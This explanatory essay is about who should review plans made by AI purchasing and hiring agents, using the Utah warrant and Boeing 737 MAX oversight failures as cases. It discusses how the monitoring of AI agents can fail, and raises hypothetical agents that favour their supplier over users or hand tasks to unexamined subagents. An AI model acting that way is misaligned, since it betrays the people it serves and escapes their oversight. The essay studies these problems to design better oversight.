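The group might do better to stop claiming that a person makes these decisions. The 2018 guidelines describe, for example, an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need a fully automated first sift because people cannot practically read them all. A volume of 100 a day probably would not justify this. If it did, rejected applicants could ask for a human review, and the recruiter's five hours would cover 25 of them at 12 minutes each. Those 25 would get a real examination, which none of the 100 gets now. But an applicant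 who doesn't know that the agent misread her nursing certificate has no particular reason to ask, so the recruiter would need to keep some of those hours for a random sample of uncontested rejections.

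## When to hand a decision to an institution

A recruiter with 100 applications a day can't solve the problem herself, because her employer, the hospital group, chose both the workload and the screening software. The group could take part of the decision away from her. *Institutional delegation* means giving a decision, or the setting of rules for it, to a body with a mandate and duties instead of relying on an individual's sign-off. The body might be a hiring panel, a medicines committee or, for a government agency, an elected council. Some kinds of delegation reduce the number of plans people have to read, while others only change who reads them.

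### Cases, rules and systems

Suppose that 40 of the hospital group's 400 daily plans propose a different drug because the usual one is out of stock. (The group's figures are illustrative.) The group's medicines committee, made up of seven doctors, pharmacists and nurses, could take over these plans in three ways.

The committee could decide each case itself. It knows more about drugs than the buyers do, so it might decide better, but 40 plans would still arrive every day and each would still take 12 minutes to read. One reader would need 8 hours a day for that, and seven members who each read every plan would need 56 hours between them. The work would shift from the buyers to people whose time costs more, and they would probably start to skim as well. Having the committee decide each case makes sense for rare and expensive choices, such as which scanner to buy.

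The institution could write a standing rule for the whole class of plans. One meeting would then cover thousands of substitutions, and a person would review only those outside the rule.

The committee could instead certify the system that makes or filters the plans. It would look at how the purchasing agent or the filter performed on test plans, decide what the group may use it for, and set conditions. One certification could cover all 400 daily plans, but it would not establish that any particular plan is safe. The committee would also have to repeat the certification whenever the software changed in a way that mattered.

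### Green's argument against relying on individual overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that governments should stop treating oversight by individuals as their main protection against bad algorithms. By human oversight he means a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge considering a risk score before releasing a defendant. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that an official must keep discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

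His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid with a token signature, and they do not cover the many high-stakes systems where an official already makes the final decision.

Giving officials discretion does not solve the problem, because they often use it badly. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

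Policies on meaningful oversight call for overseers who can override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Officials can usually override it already. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Green does cite a contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that people sometimes catch mistakes, but argues that most of the evidence is against their doing so reliably.

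Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and requiring discretion allowed it to approve the tool without resolving them.

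Oversight can also turn officials into the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the chief and the software companies had put the unreliable system into use.

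Better training and design might help, but Green leaves open how much. He gives three reasons for doubt. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially when an agency bought the algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff. The policies also call for both consistency and discretion but don't mention that the two conflict. And even a perfect overseer could not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as accurate mass surveillance.

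### Justify the system, then let the public decide

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. Green rules out some uses, however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, whether the agency should use it depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, including whether outsiders can inspect it and whether tests show that it is accurate and fair for that task.

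| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If an agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must also show that the combination works. Researchers would test it first in a laboratory with ordinary people, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then with the officials who would use it. None of the 41 policies required such testing before deployment.

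In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and cannot use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. The model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final decision responds to them, as American agencies already do when they make regulations.

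This is certification as described above, but the human check must also pass a test. The hospital group could apply the same test to its buyers. If buyers stop 15% of harmful plans when they skim, the group could not list "a buyer approves every plan" as a safeguard.

There is stronger evidence for the problem than for Green's two-stage remedy. Most studies of the problem concern people who receive a single prediction, such as a risk score, though low detection rates among people who oversee coding agents suggest that plans are no easier to review. Green does not report a trial of the two stages, and public approval could legitimise a bad system just as a signature can. A private hospital group also has no voters, so it would need some other way to answer to its patients.

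### What individual judgement adds

The strongest reason to leave decisions with individuals is that rules and algorithms cannot anticipate every case. Officials who deal directly with the public, such as social workers and judges, have to treat people alike and also respond to their circumstances. Green accepts that these aims conflict and that no formula balances them correctly. A committee's rule can also fail to anticipate a case, even if no computer is involved. The medicines committee can decide that two tablets are equivalent, but it doesn't know that a patient on the third floor can't swallow the larger one.

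Two further reasons apply mainly to decisions about people. One is dignity, since many people feel dehumanised when an algorithm evaluates them. The other is the chance to contest a decision. An applicant can explain to a recruiter why her certificate has a different surname, but with an automated system she may never learn that the surname was the problem. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each application doesn't adequately address either concern. These concerns don't matter much for decisions about printer paper.

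Green would also leave decisions that need much discretion to people, so these arguments conflict with his less than they seem to. The disagreement is about what to do when those people are overloaded. Mitchell and colleagues would improve reviewers' working conditions. Besides the tests and rotation described earlier, they propose letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, having software check whatever needs no judgement, enforcing breaks, and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

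Batching related decisions might save a lot of time. If a factory closure causes ten of the day's 40 substitutions, a pharmacist could perhaps judge them together in half an hour, rather than one at a time in two hours.

Mitchell and colleagues also give a reason why certification cannot replace review. People use agents to handle tasks that nobody has spelled out, so nobody can list all the ways the agents might fail. Testing many-step behaviour thoroughly is also expensive. Some mistakes will therefore appear only when the agent is at work, and someone must be able to stop them.

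When a capable reviewer lacks time or information, repairing the review process should come before handing the decision to an institution, because repair is quicker to try and keeps her knowledge of particular cases. Repair won't help much when she lacks expertise. A buyer with a better screen, regular breaks and 12 minutes for each plan still doesn't know which epilepsy drugs can safely replace each other.

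### Formal and real authority

Someone with too many plans to approve may already have lost control over the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she does better to accept his proposal than to choose something else blindly. When she has too many decisions to learn about any of them, her subordinate has real authority over them, even though she keeps the right to decide.

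In their model, the superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Her preferred option is worth B to her. His preferred option is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more closely their aims match. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, if she can overrule him she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

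because she picks her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts his proposal, if he has one. If she gives up the right to overrule him, she can expect

e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

because he now picks his favourite whenever he is informed. With both probabilities fixed, the first amount exceeds the second by

E × e × (1 − α) × B

which is what the right to overrule is worth. It is worth nothing if she never learns enough to use it, or if the two always agree.

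For the hospital group, suppose that the agent always has a proposal (e = 1), the best plan is worth $200, and the agent's choice is worth 90% of that on average. A buyer who reads each plan for 12 minutes and understands 70% of them gains $14 a plan from being able to overrule the agent. If she skims each for 3 minutes and understands 15%, she gains $3 a plan, only slightly more than the $2.40 her time costs. The agent then has real authority over the 85% of plans she doesn't understand, although she formally approves all of them.

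The averages depend on the basic model's assumption that the subordinate's favourite option never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, which makes it sensible for her to accept it blindly. That assumption fails for latex gloves. If some proposals could be disastrous, she can do better by approving nothing until he provides evidence that his proposal isn't one of them. Aghion and Tirole note that this works when she can verify the evidence. A specification that lists the glove material would meet that condition.

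### Why a committee needs the last word

Another reason in the model to give a committee formal authority is that people put less work into a proposal if they expect someone to overrule it. Suppose the hospital group's medical director learns enough to choose a substitution rule herself half the time (E = 0.5). The medicines committee values getting its own rule at b and her choice at b/2. For the committee, finding a good rule with probability e takes effort equivalent to a loss of b × e²/2.

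If the director can overrule the committee, its work matters only in the half of cases where she is uninformed. A little more work brings an extra benefit of 0.5b and an extra burden of b × e, so the committee stops at e = 0.5. If she cannot overrule it, the benefit of success is the value of getting its own rule minus what it would get otherwise, or b − 0.5 × 0.5b = 0.75b, so it works until e = 0.75.

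With these values in the two formulas, the director gets 0.5B + 0.25αB if she keeps the right to overrule, and 0.125B + 0.75αB if she gives it up. Giving it up is better if α is above 0.75. If the committee's favourite rule is worth 90% as much to her as her own, she should give up the right, because she gains from the committee's extra work. If the rule is worth only half as much, perhaps because the committee ignores cost, she should keep the right.

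Being overruled can make committee members research less carefully, which is a reason to give a committee authority. A software purchasing agent researches suppliers just as carefully after a buyer overrules it, so this reason does not apply to software. Aghion and Tirole also find that a firm can benefit from giving managers more subordinates than they can supervise, because subordinates take more initiative when their manager is too busy to interfere. Overloading the people who supervise software agents would reduce the firm's control without increasing initiative.

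A middle course is to let the subordinate start work without approval, while the superior keeps the power to stop it later. Stopping work has drawbacks, so she will intervene only when a mistake is serious enough to outweigh them. This suits decisions that are easy to reverse, as long as someone notices the mistakes.

### Inspections and complaints

An institution can look for mistakes or wait for others to report them. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared these as ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. Congress can conduct what they called "police patrols", examining a sample of an agency's work for violations. It can also set up "fire alarms", which are procedures that let citizens and organised groups complain, and investigate when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because with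 patrols it spends time on conduct that harms nobody and still misses most violations.

Whether this is true for the hospital group depends on how often harmed patients complain. Suppose a flaw in the medicines committee's rule harms one patient each working day. A pharmacist inspects a random 2 of the 40 daily substitutions and recognises 70% of the harmful ones she reads, so she has a 3.5% chance of catching any given harmful substitution.

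| How the committee learns of the flaw | Chance for each harmed patient | Average number harmed before it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about an obvious harm, such as a rash | 50% | 2 |
| Random inspection | 3.5% | 29 |
| Complaints about a hidden harm, such as a slightly weaker drug | 1% | 100 |

Complaints work much better when the harm is obvious than when it is hidden. A harm is hidden if the person affected doesn't know about it or can't connect it to the decision, as with the applicant whose nursing certificate the agent misread. Green criticises rights to request a human review partly for this reason. Small losses spread over many people are also easy to miss, since no one has much reason to report an overcharge of 20 cents.

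Complaints can also come too late. If a ward takes three weeks to report a problem, the agents will have made another 600 substitutions under the same rule. A faster agent could make that many in an afternoon. For irreversible harm, the institution needs a check that runs before the order goes out, because complaints and later inspections would only protect future patients.

### Why the usual controls may fail with AI agents

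Organisations have long experience of controlling people who act for them. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) uses economics and the common law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, to ask how much of that experience applies to AI agents. Many of the problems are the same. An employer knows less than a job candidate about the candidate's abilities, and a company that installs an AI agent may not know how it will perform in a new setting. Instructions to people and to AI agents both leave gaps. An AI agent told to make a million dollars on a retail website still has to work out which methods its user would allow.

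The remedies apply less well to AI agents. Bonuses and penalties work because people care about money, and an AI agent may not. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement might also fail when agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Developers shape agents' behaviour with rewards during training, but the hospital group has no control over that, and fining its purchasing agent won't make it read specifications. The group can write a penalty into its contract with the agent's supplier, or stop using the agent.

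Software is easier to supervise than staff in one respect, because the group can repeat its seeded tests after every update, whereas no employee would tolerate being tested so often. Certification is therefore more practical than Kolt's warning might suggest, although seeded tests can miss some problems.

Loyalty is harder to test. Kolt points out that commercial companies build the most advanced agents, and these agents don't by default show the single-minded loyalty to users that the law expects of a human agent. If a drug wholesaler supplied the purchasing agent, the group would want to know how often the agent recommends that wholesaler's products.

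AI agents can also pass work to other agents. Under the common law, someone acting for another person may generally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that person consents, or if they can't ask in an emergency. The medicines committee could adopt the same default. An agent allowed to substitute drugs under the committee's rule should not be able to hand the task to another agent the committee has never examined.

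### Six questions for choosing who decides

The hospital group can put these considerations in order and apply them to each kind of plan.

1. Does the law permit delegation? Some decisions require real human involvement, and a committee's rule does not remove that duty.
2. Does the signer have the time and expertise? If she has both, she may be the right person to decide. If she is short only of time or information, the group should first try a filter, a clearer screen or batches. If she lacks expertise, the decision should go to someone who has it.
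3. Who bears the harm? If it falls on patients or applicants, who have no say over the signer, an institution that has to consider them should at least set the limits.
4. Does the signer have a conflict of interest? A buyer who earns a bonus for savings should not decide whether a cheaper drug is good enough, however much time she has.
5. Do the cases repeat? If so, a body can write a rule or certify a system. If not, a panel or a qualified person should decide the single case.
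6. Can the group undo a mistake? If it can do so cheaply, plans can run first and inspectors can check a sample later. If it can't, the check has to come before the action.

| Decision | Facts that matter most | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder printer paper | It repeats, the buyer understands it, and returns are cheap | The buyer, through a standing rule |
| Replace an out-of-stock drug | It repeats, patients bear the harm, and the buyer lacks the expertise | The medicines committee writes a rule, and a pharmacist takes the exceptions |
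| Buy a scanner | It happens once and is expensive to reverse | A panel decides the case |
| Reject a job applicant | Particular facts matter, and the law may require real human involvement | A recruiter, with a limit on her caseload set by the board |

The answers can conflict. Drug substitutions repeat, which favours a rule, but some cannot be undone, which favours checking each one. The committee can address both by writing a narrow rule and having software enforce it before any order goes out.

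### The committee's six hours

The medicines committee spends 42 person-hours, in a six-hour meeting, writing a rule for drug substitutions. Reading the 40 daily plans carefully takes 8 hours a day, half the time the group has for careful reviews. After about five working days, the rule has therefore saved as much time as the committee spent writing it (42 / 8 = 5.25).

That is the most favourable way to count. If the buyers had been skimming the plans at 3 minutes each, the rule would save only 2 hours a day and take 21 working days to recover the time spent making it. Some plans will also need a person to review them. Under the rule, an agent may order a replacement with the same active ingredient, strength and form from a list of approved products. The committee excludes drugs for which a small change in the amount absorbed can be dangerous, including some for epilepsy. Suppose that on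 an average day 32 of the 40 plans satisfy the rule and run, the software refuses 2 that clearly break it, and 6 go to a pharmacist, who also checks 2 of the 32 at random. Her eight reviews take 1.6 hours, so the rule saves 6.4 hours a day and recovers the time spent making it in about six and a half working days.

Even if the committee met for another six hours every month to keep the rule up to date, those meetings would use only about a third of the time saved.

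### What the rule would miss

Over 20 working days the agents submit 800 substitution plans. If one in 50 is harmful, as in the group's other purchases, there are 16 harmful plans. Suppose the software refuses 8 of these, sends 4 to the pharmacist and lets 4 run. The pharmacist stops 70% of the harmful plans she reads.

| Arrangement | Reading time per day | Harmful plans let through per month |
|---|---|---|
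| Buyers skim every plan | 2 hours | 13.6 |
| A pharmacist reads every plan carefully | 8 hours | 4.8 |
| Committee's rule, with exceptions and random checks | 1.6 hours | 5.0 |

The rule performs almost as well as a pharmacist who reads everything, and takes a fifth of the time. This depends on the committee having foreseen half of the dangers well enough to refuse those plans outright. If it had foreseen only a quarter, and the other four harmful plans also ran, the rule would let through about 9 a month, which would still be better than skimming but much worse than careful reading.

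A tired pharmacist misses errors partly by chance, so she might catch a mistake on Tuesday that she would have missed on Monday. A flaw in a rule causes the same mistake every time. If the rule doesn't mention that one manufacturer's vials have latex stoppers, every allergic patient who needs that drug is at risk until someone notices. The committee can then correct the rule by adding a sentence, but it can't correct a pharmacist's lapses in attention that way.

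Other misses come from facts that purchasing records don't contain. A patient may have been stable for years on one brand. A manufacturer may change a tablet's coating after the committee has approved it. Two permitted substitutes may arrive in the same week in nearly identical boxes, and a nurse may confuse them, even though each order was fine by itself.

The rule misses four cases a month, and the random checks would find one of them only about once every six months. The group therefore has to rely on the wards to report obvious reactions, and the pharmacist should use some of her checks on recently added or altered products, which the committee knows least about.

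### What should go back to a person

The rule should send a plan to the pharmacist when:

- a ward has recorded a reason to avoid the usual substitute
- the manufacturer has changed the product since the committee approved it
- the catalogue lacks a fact that the rule depends on
- no approved product is available and a delay could harm patients
- a doctor, nurse or patient objects.

These plans should go to the pharmacist rather than a buyer, who would have no better grounds for a decision than before. The pharmacist also needs the power to depart from the rule, because if she can only confirm the software's answer, her approval will be another formality.

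She should also be able to suspend the rule without waiting for the committee's next meeting. If two wards report reactions to the same replacement drug, she could stop the agents that afternoon and go back to having someone read all 40 daily plans, which would take up to 8 hours a day until the committee could meet.

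## What makes a reviewing institution accountable

The medicines committee could approve drug rules as carelessly as the buyers approved glove orders. Its members have other jobs, most proposals will be sound, and after a year without an accident they may stop opening the files. People are also less likely to question a committee's approval than a buyer's, so a bad approval may stand for longer. The hospital group therefore needs an *accountable institution*, a body that must give reasons, is open to outside inspection and appeal, and bears consequences for its errors.

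Judges and aviation regulators have far more authority than a hospital committee, but there is evidence that both have approved things without examining them properly.

### Search warrants in Utah

Police in the United States often need a warrant from a judge to search a home or a phone. An officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether it shows *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. The judge does not work for the police and can refuse the warrant.

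*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examines how closely judges review warrant applications, using 33,465 that police in Utah submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, the roughly 120 judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. With withdrawals included, the rates are 90% and 97%, as the legal review site Jotwell points out. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

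The true reading times were probably even shorter. Utah's system measures the time from when the judge opens the application to when the judge sends a decision, so the three minutes include any editing of the warrant and any interruptions. Judges were also quick before applications went online. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

A quick review may still be careful if the document is short, so the researchers compared the time judges spent on each approved application with its word count. Adults read nonfiction at an average of about 238 words a minute, and lawyers may read faster. Even at 650 words a minute, judges could not have finished a substantial share of the affidavits in the time they took. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full.

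They also found a correlation of only 0.07 between an affidavit's length and its review time, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests a perfunctory reading. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data include applications that stayed open for many hours, and a few of those can make a real relationship look weak. When the researchers controlled for other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute of review time. That is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for a particular word, so this result also suggests skimming.

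Some of the skimming may be harmless, because much of the median affidavit's 979 words is standard text on subjects like the officer's qualifications. The facts of the case take up a median of 465 words, which an average adult could read in about two minutes. A judge who skipped the rest would have nearly a minute left to think. But when the researchers counted only the facts, many reviews were still too short for the judge to have read them.

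Simple cases do not explain the speed either. Applications for a blood test in drink-driving cases are nearly identical, and judges approved them in a median of two minutes. Excluding these applications raises the median for all approvals only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmitted applications adds three seconds to the median, and excluding near-duplicates shortens it slightly.

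The approval rate could be high even if judges review carefully, because probable cause is a low standard, officers learn what judges accept, and prosecutors check some applications first. Officers can also correct a refused application and resubmit it. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what share of applications deserved approval. They reject the idea that judges approve everything automatically, because refusals took a median of nearly seven minutes and some judges approved fewer than 80% of applications.

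But other judges, sometimes in the same district, approved almost all of the applications. Police officers said in interviews that they had held applications back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

The researchers then read 231 approved applications, chosen at random. Most appeared to meet the legal standard, but several had very little support. In one, an officer who had found a stolen gun under a car seat requested DNA samples from two people without explaining what the DNA had to do with the gun.

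### Why the mistakes persist

Judges in Utah review warrants during on-call shifts, often late at night, when they also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and first decisions on bail. The daily number of applications rose from about 27 in 2017 to 42 in January 2020.

The district figures suggest that the number of warrants is not the main cause. The Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, received about 15 applications a day over the period, while the rural Seventh received about two every three days. Yet the median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both districts and in four of the state's other six. This does not rule out fatigue, because rural judges have other work as well.

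A better explanation may be that judges rarely find out when they were wrong. They hear only from the officer, because the person whose home the police want to search doesn't know about the application. If a court later finds the warrant invalid, it can still admit the evidence when the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Refused applications disappear from the state's records within weeks or months, so nobody can compare them with approved ones. When de Figueiredo and colleagues described their results, judges were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

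Most of the proposed reforms are meant to supply this missing feedback. A second judge could review a colleague's decisions as they are made, during a randomly chosen hour. Groups of judges, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers could reread past decisions together. Courts could publish their data and show judges their own review times. The researchers also suggest more judges, specialised reviewers, and panels for high-impact warrants, such as those that let police enter a home without knocking. They advise against a minimum review time, because a judge could leave the page open until the time had passed.

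The evidence for these reforms is much weaker than the evidence for the problem. The argument for audits draws on studies of taxpayers and others who expected to be checked, not on an experiment with judges. Still, random re-examination takes few resources, and a court that tried it would at least learn how many of its approvals a second judge would have refused.

### How Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft

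The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do many of its checks on new aircraft, under a scheme called organization designation authorization. At Boeing, engineers on the company's payroll decide, under FAA oversight, whether parts of Boeing's designs comply with federal rules.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing originally designed MCAS for a high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive.

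The FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The FAA members had not worked on the aircraft. In the covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair asks whether poor communication helps explain why nobody dealt with the consequences of these changes.

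The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's anti-stall system, and was too little involved, to assess properly how Boeing proposed to certify it. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the panel's finding that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (Roll Call, 2019) reports that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system.

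The employees who made the delegated checks knew more about the aircraft but were less independent. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (AIN, 2019) reports that the panel found "undue pressures" on them. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived potential undue pressure.

Investigators disagree about how much to blame delegation itself. The panel, as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel* (2019), held that delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the FAA is sufficiently engaged. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure call the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blame regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

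Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the rules required Boeing to reassess only its changes and the areas they affected. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that the process dealt badly with the combined effect of many changes. Its chair warned that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex system safe.

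The medicines committee could make the same mistake with the purchasing agent. Suppose the supplier first lets the agent compare tablet strengths, then read ward requests, and then place orders overnight. Each update may look harmless by itself, but after the third, the agent can misread a request and order the wrong tablets before anyone arrives in the morning. After a significant change, the committee should test the whole agent as well as the part that changed.

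### What changed after the crashes

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, which certify that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who make delegated checks, penalises managers who interfere with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again in September 2025.

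Oversight improved more slowly. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that these weaknesses led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and that the FAA still had to develop a way to focus its oversight of delegated checks on the greatest risks. Two years after the second crash, the FAA had not established thorough oversight of Boeing's delegated employees and was short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Shepardson (2021) reported that the FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

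The old relationship between Boeing and the FAA also continued during the tests meant to show the aircraft was safe again. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. It also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing had made its delegated employees more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through salary and furlough decisions.

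### Eight requirements and their tests

The Utah judges had independence and authority but little feedback. Boeing's employees had expertise and access to the aircraft, but their employer gained from approval. The FAA had legal power over both Boeing and the design, but not enough information or staff. An institution can therefore be strong in most respects and still fail because of one weakness, so an outsider should test each requirement separately.

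| Requirement | A test that an outsider could apply |
|---|---|
| Written mandate | Give the mandate and three real cases to someone who doesn't know the body. Can she tell which ones it must decide, and what it may refuse? |
| Independence | Find out who appoints, pays and promotes the reviewers. Does any of these people gain when the reviewers approve? |
| Access to evidence | Pick an old approval at random. Did the reviewers have the original documents, or only the applicant's summary? |
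| Expertise | Give the reviewers cases with known defects and plenty of time. Do they find them? |
| Workload limit | Multiply the number of decisions by the time a careful one takes. Is the result less than the hours available, and what happened when the body last reached its limit? |
| Published reasons | Read ten decisions, including refusals. Does each one cite a fact that a reader could check? |
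| Appeal | Take the position of someone harmed by an approval. Can she get a new decision from different people before the harm gets worse? |
| Consequences for error | Ask about the last serious mistake. What did the body lose, or have to do again? |

A reviewing body's mandate should cover changes as well as first approvals. Otherwise the body can approve a harmless system and never review what it becomes, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. The mandate should also let the body refuse approval for reasons that no rule anticipated, because a product can comply with every rule and still be dangerous.

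Independence is hardest to arrange when the people who understand a product best all work for the company that makes it. A regulator can still use these employees' knowledge if they report directly to the regulator and the company can't punish them. In the hospital group, the purchasing department gains from cheap substitutes, so it shouldn't choose the committee's members, though its staff may be the best people to explain the prices.

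Access to evidence has to include the power to look for things the applicant did not mention. If the FAA knew MCAS only as the documents described it, more access to those documents would not have helped. The medicines committee should be able to contact a manufacturer, test the agent and read reports from the wards without asking the agent's supplier first.

Seeded test plans can be used to check reviewers' expertise directly, instead of arguing about their qualifications. The Utah figures are only suggestive about which qualifications matter. Judges with law degrees approved less often than those without. Former prosecutors took about two minutes longer than others and approved less often, while former defence lawyers took less time, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers warn that none of these associations proves a cause.

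The short reviews in Utah's quiet districts show that a workload limit cannot guarantee careful work. A limit is still necessary, because a committee with two minutes for each proposal can't examine it even if every member wants to. The outsider should be suspicious of a body that claims to have a limit but has never delayed a decision, asked for more staff or sent work away.

Published reasons should be detailed enough for an outsider to show that they are wrong. An outsider can check "both products contain 5 mg and have the same release profile, according to the manufacturer's data sheet" in a minute, but "no safety concerns" is too vague to check. The institution should also keep refused applications for as long as approved ones. Otherwise nobody can find out how the two groups differ, which was the problem the researchers in Utah had.

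Appeals usually favour applicants, because a company knows when a committee has refused its product, while a patient may never learn that the committee approved the substitute she received. The right to appeal should therefore extend to patients and the staff who care for them. Appeals should also be decided by a deadline, because winning after six months is little use to someone who takes the drug every day.

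Consequences can do harm if they fall mainly on individuals. A pharmacist who expects to lose her job over one mistake has a reason to hide it. It is better for the institution to lose a power until it has corrected the cause. For example, the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue final certificates for the 737 MAX. The loss was serious enough for the company to notice, and the regulator could restore the power in stages.

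### The bodies that review AI

Several laws, bills and promises now provide for outside review of AI, mostly of the systems companies build and the safeguards around them. None would have a person read the glove order before it goes out, and few would have anyone look at an individual plan except as an example in a test.

| Body | What it reviews | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | A developer's systems and safeguards, every year from 2028 | Systems can change greatly between audits |
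| Certifiers in an early version of California's SB 813 | AI systems and their developers' control of risk | Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in court |
| Registry under California's AB 1405 | The auditors, not the AI systems | Being on a list does not show that an auditor does good work |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Companies' internal controls | The accord is voluntary |
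| Evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed | Models and safeguards, from inside the company | The companies can change the terms |
| Assessment bodies under the EU AI Act | The design, documents and quality management of certain high-risk systems | Most of the uses listed in the Act do not need them |

The Illinois approach is strong in that a statute, not the developer, decides that an audit must happen. Its timing is weaker, because developers release new models several times a year and an annual audit may describe a system that customers have stopped using. An outsider should check whether a major change triggers a new audit, who chooses the auditor, and whether the public can read enough of the findings to question them. If the developer chooses and pays an auditor who hopes for next year's contract, that auditor, like Boeing's delegated employees, has some financial reason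 to please the company under review.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek review, but a careless certificate might have made an injured person lose a claim she would otherwise have won. An organisation with that much influence over other people's rights should face serious consequences when it wrongly certifies a system.

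AB 1405 would help outsiders test the auditors by providing a public register and a way to report an auditor's misconduct. But an auditor's customers are unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, so the state would also have to re-examine some audits that drew no complaints.

The White House accord is the easiest to judge on consequences, because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six technology companies signed it in September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it includes an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor may still embarrass a company into fixing problems, but only if the company provides the evidence and somebody publishes the findings. At a minimum, each company should name its auditor, say what the auditor may see, and promise to say publicly if the arrangement ends.

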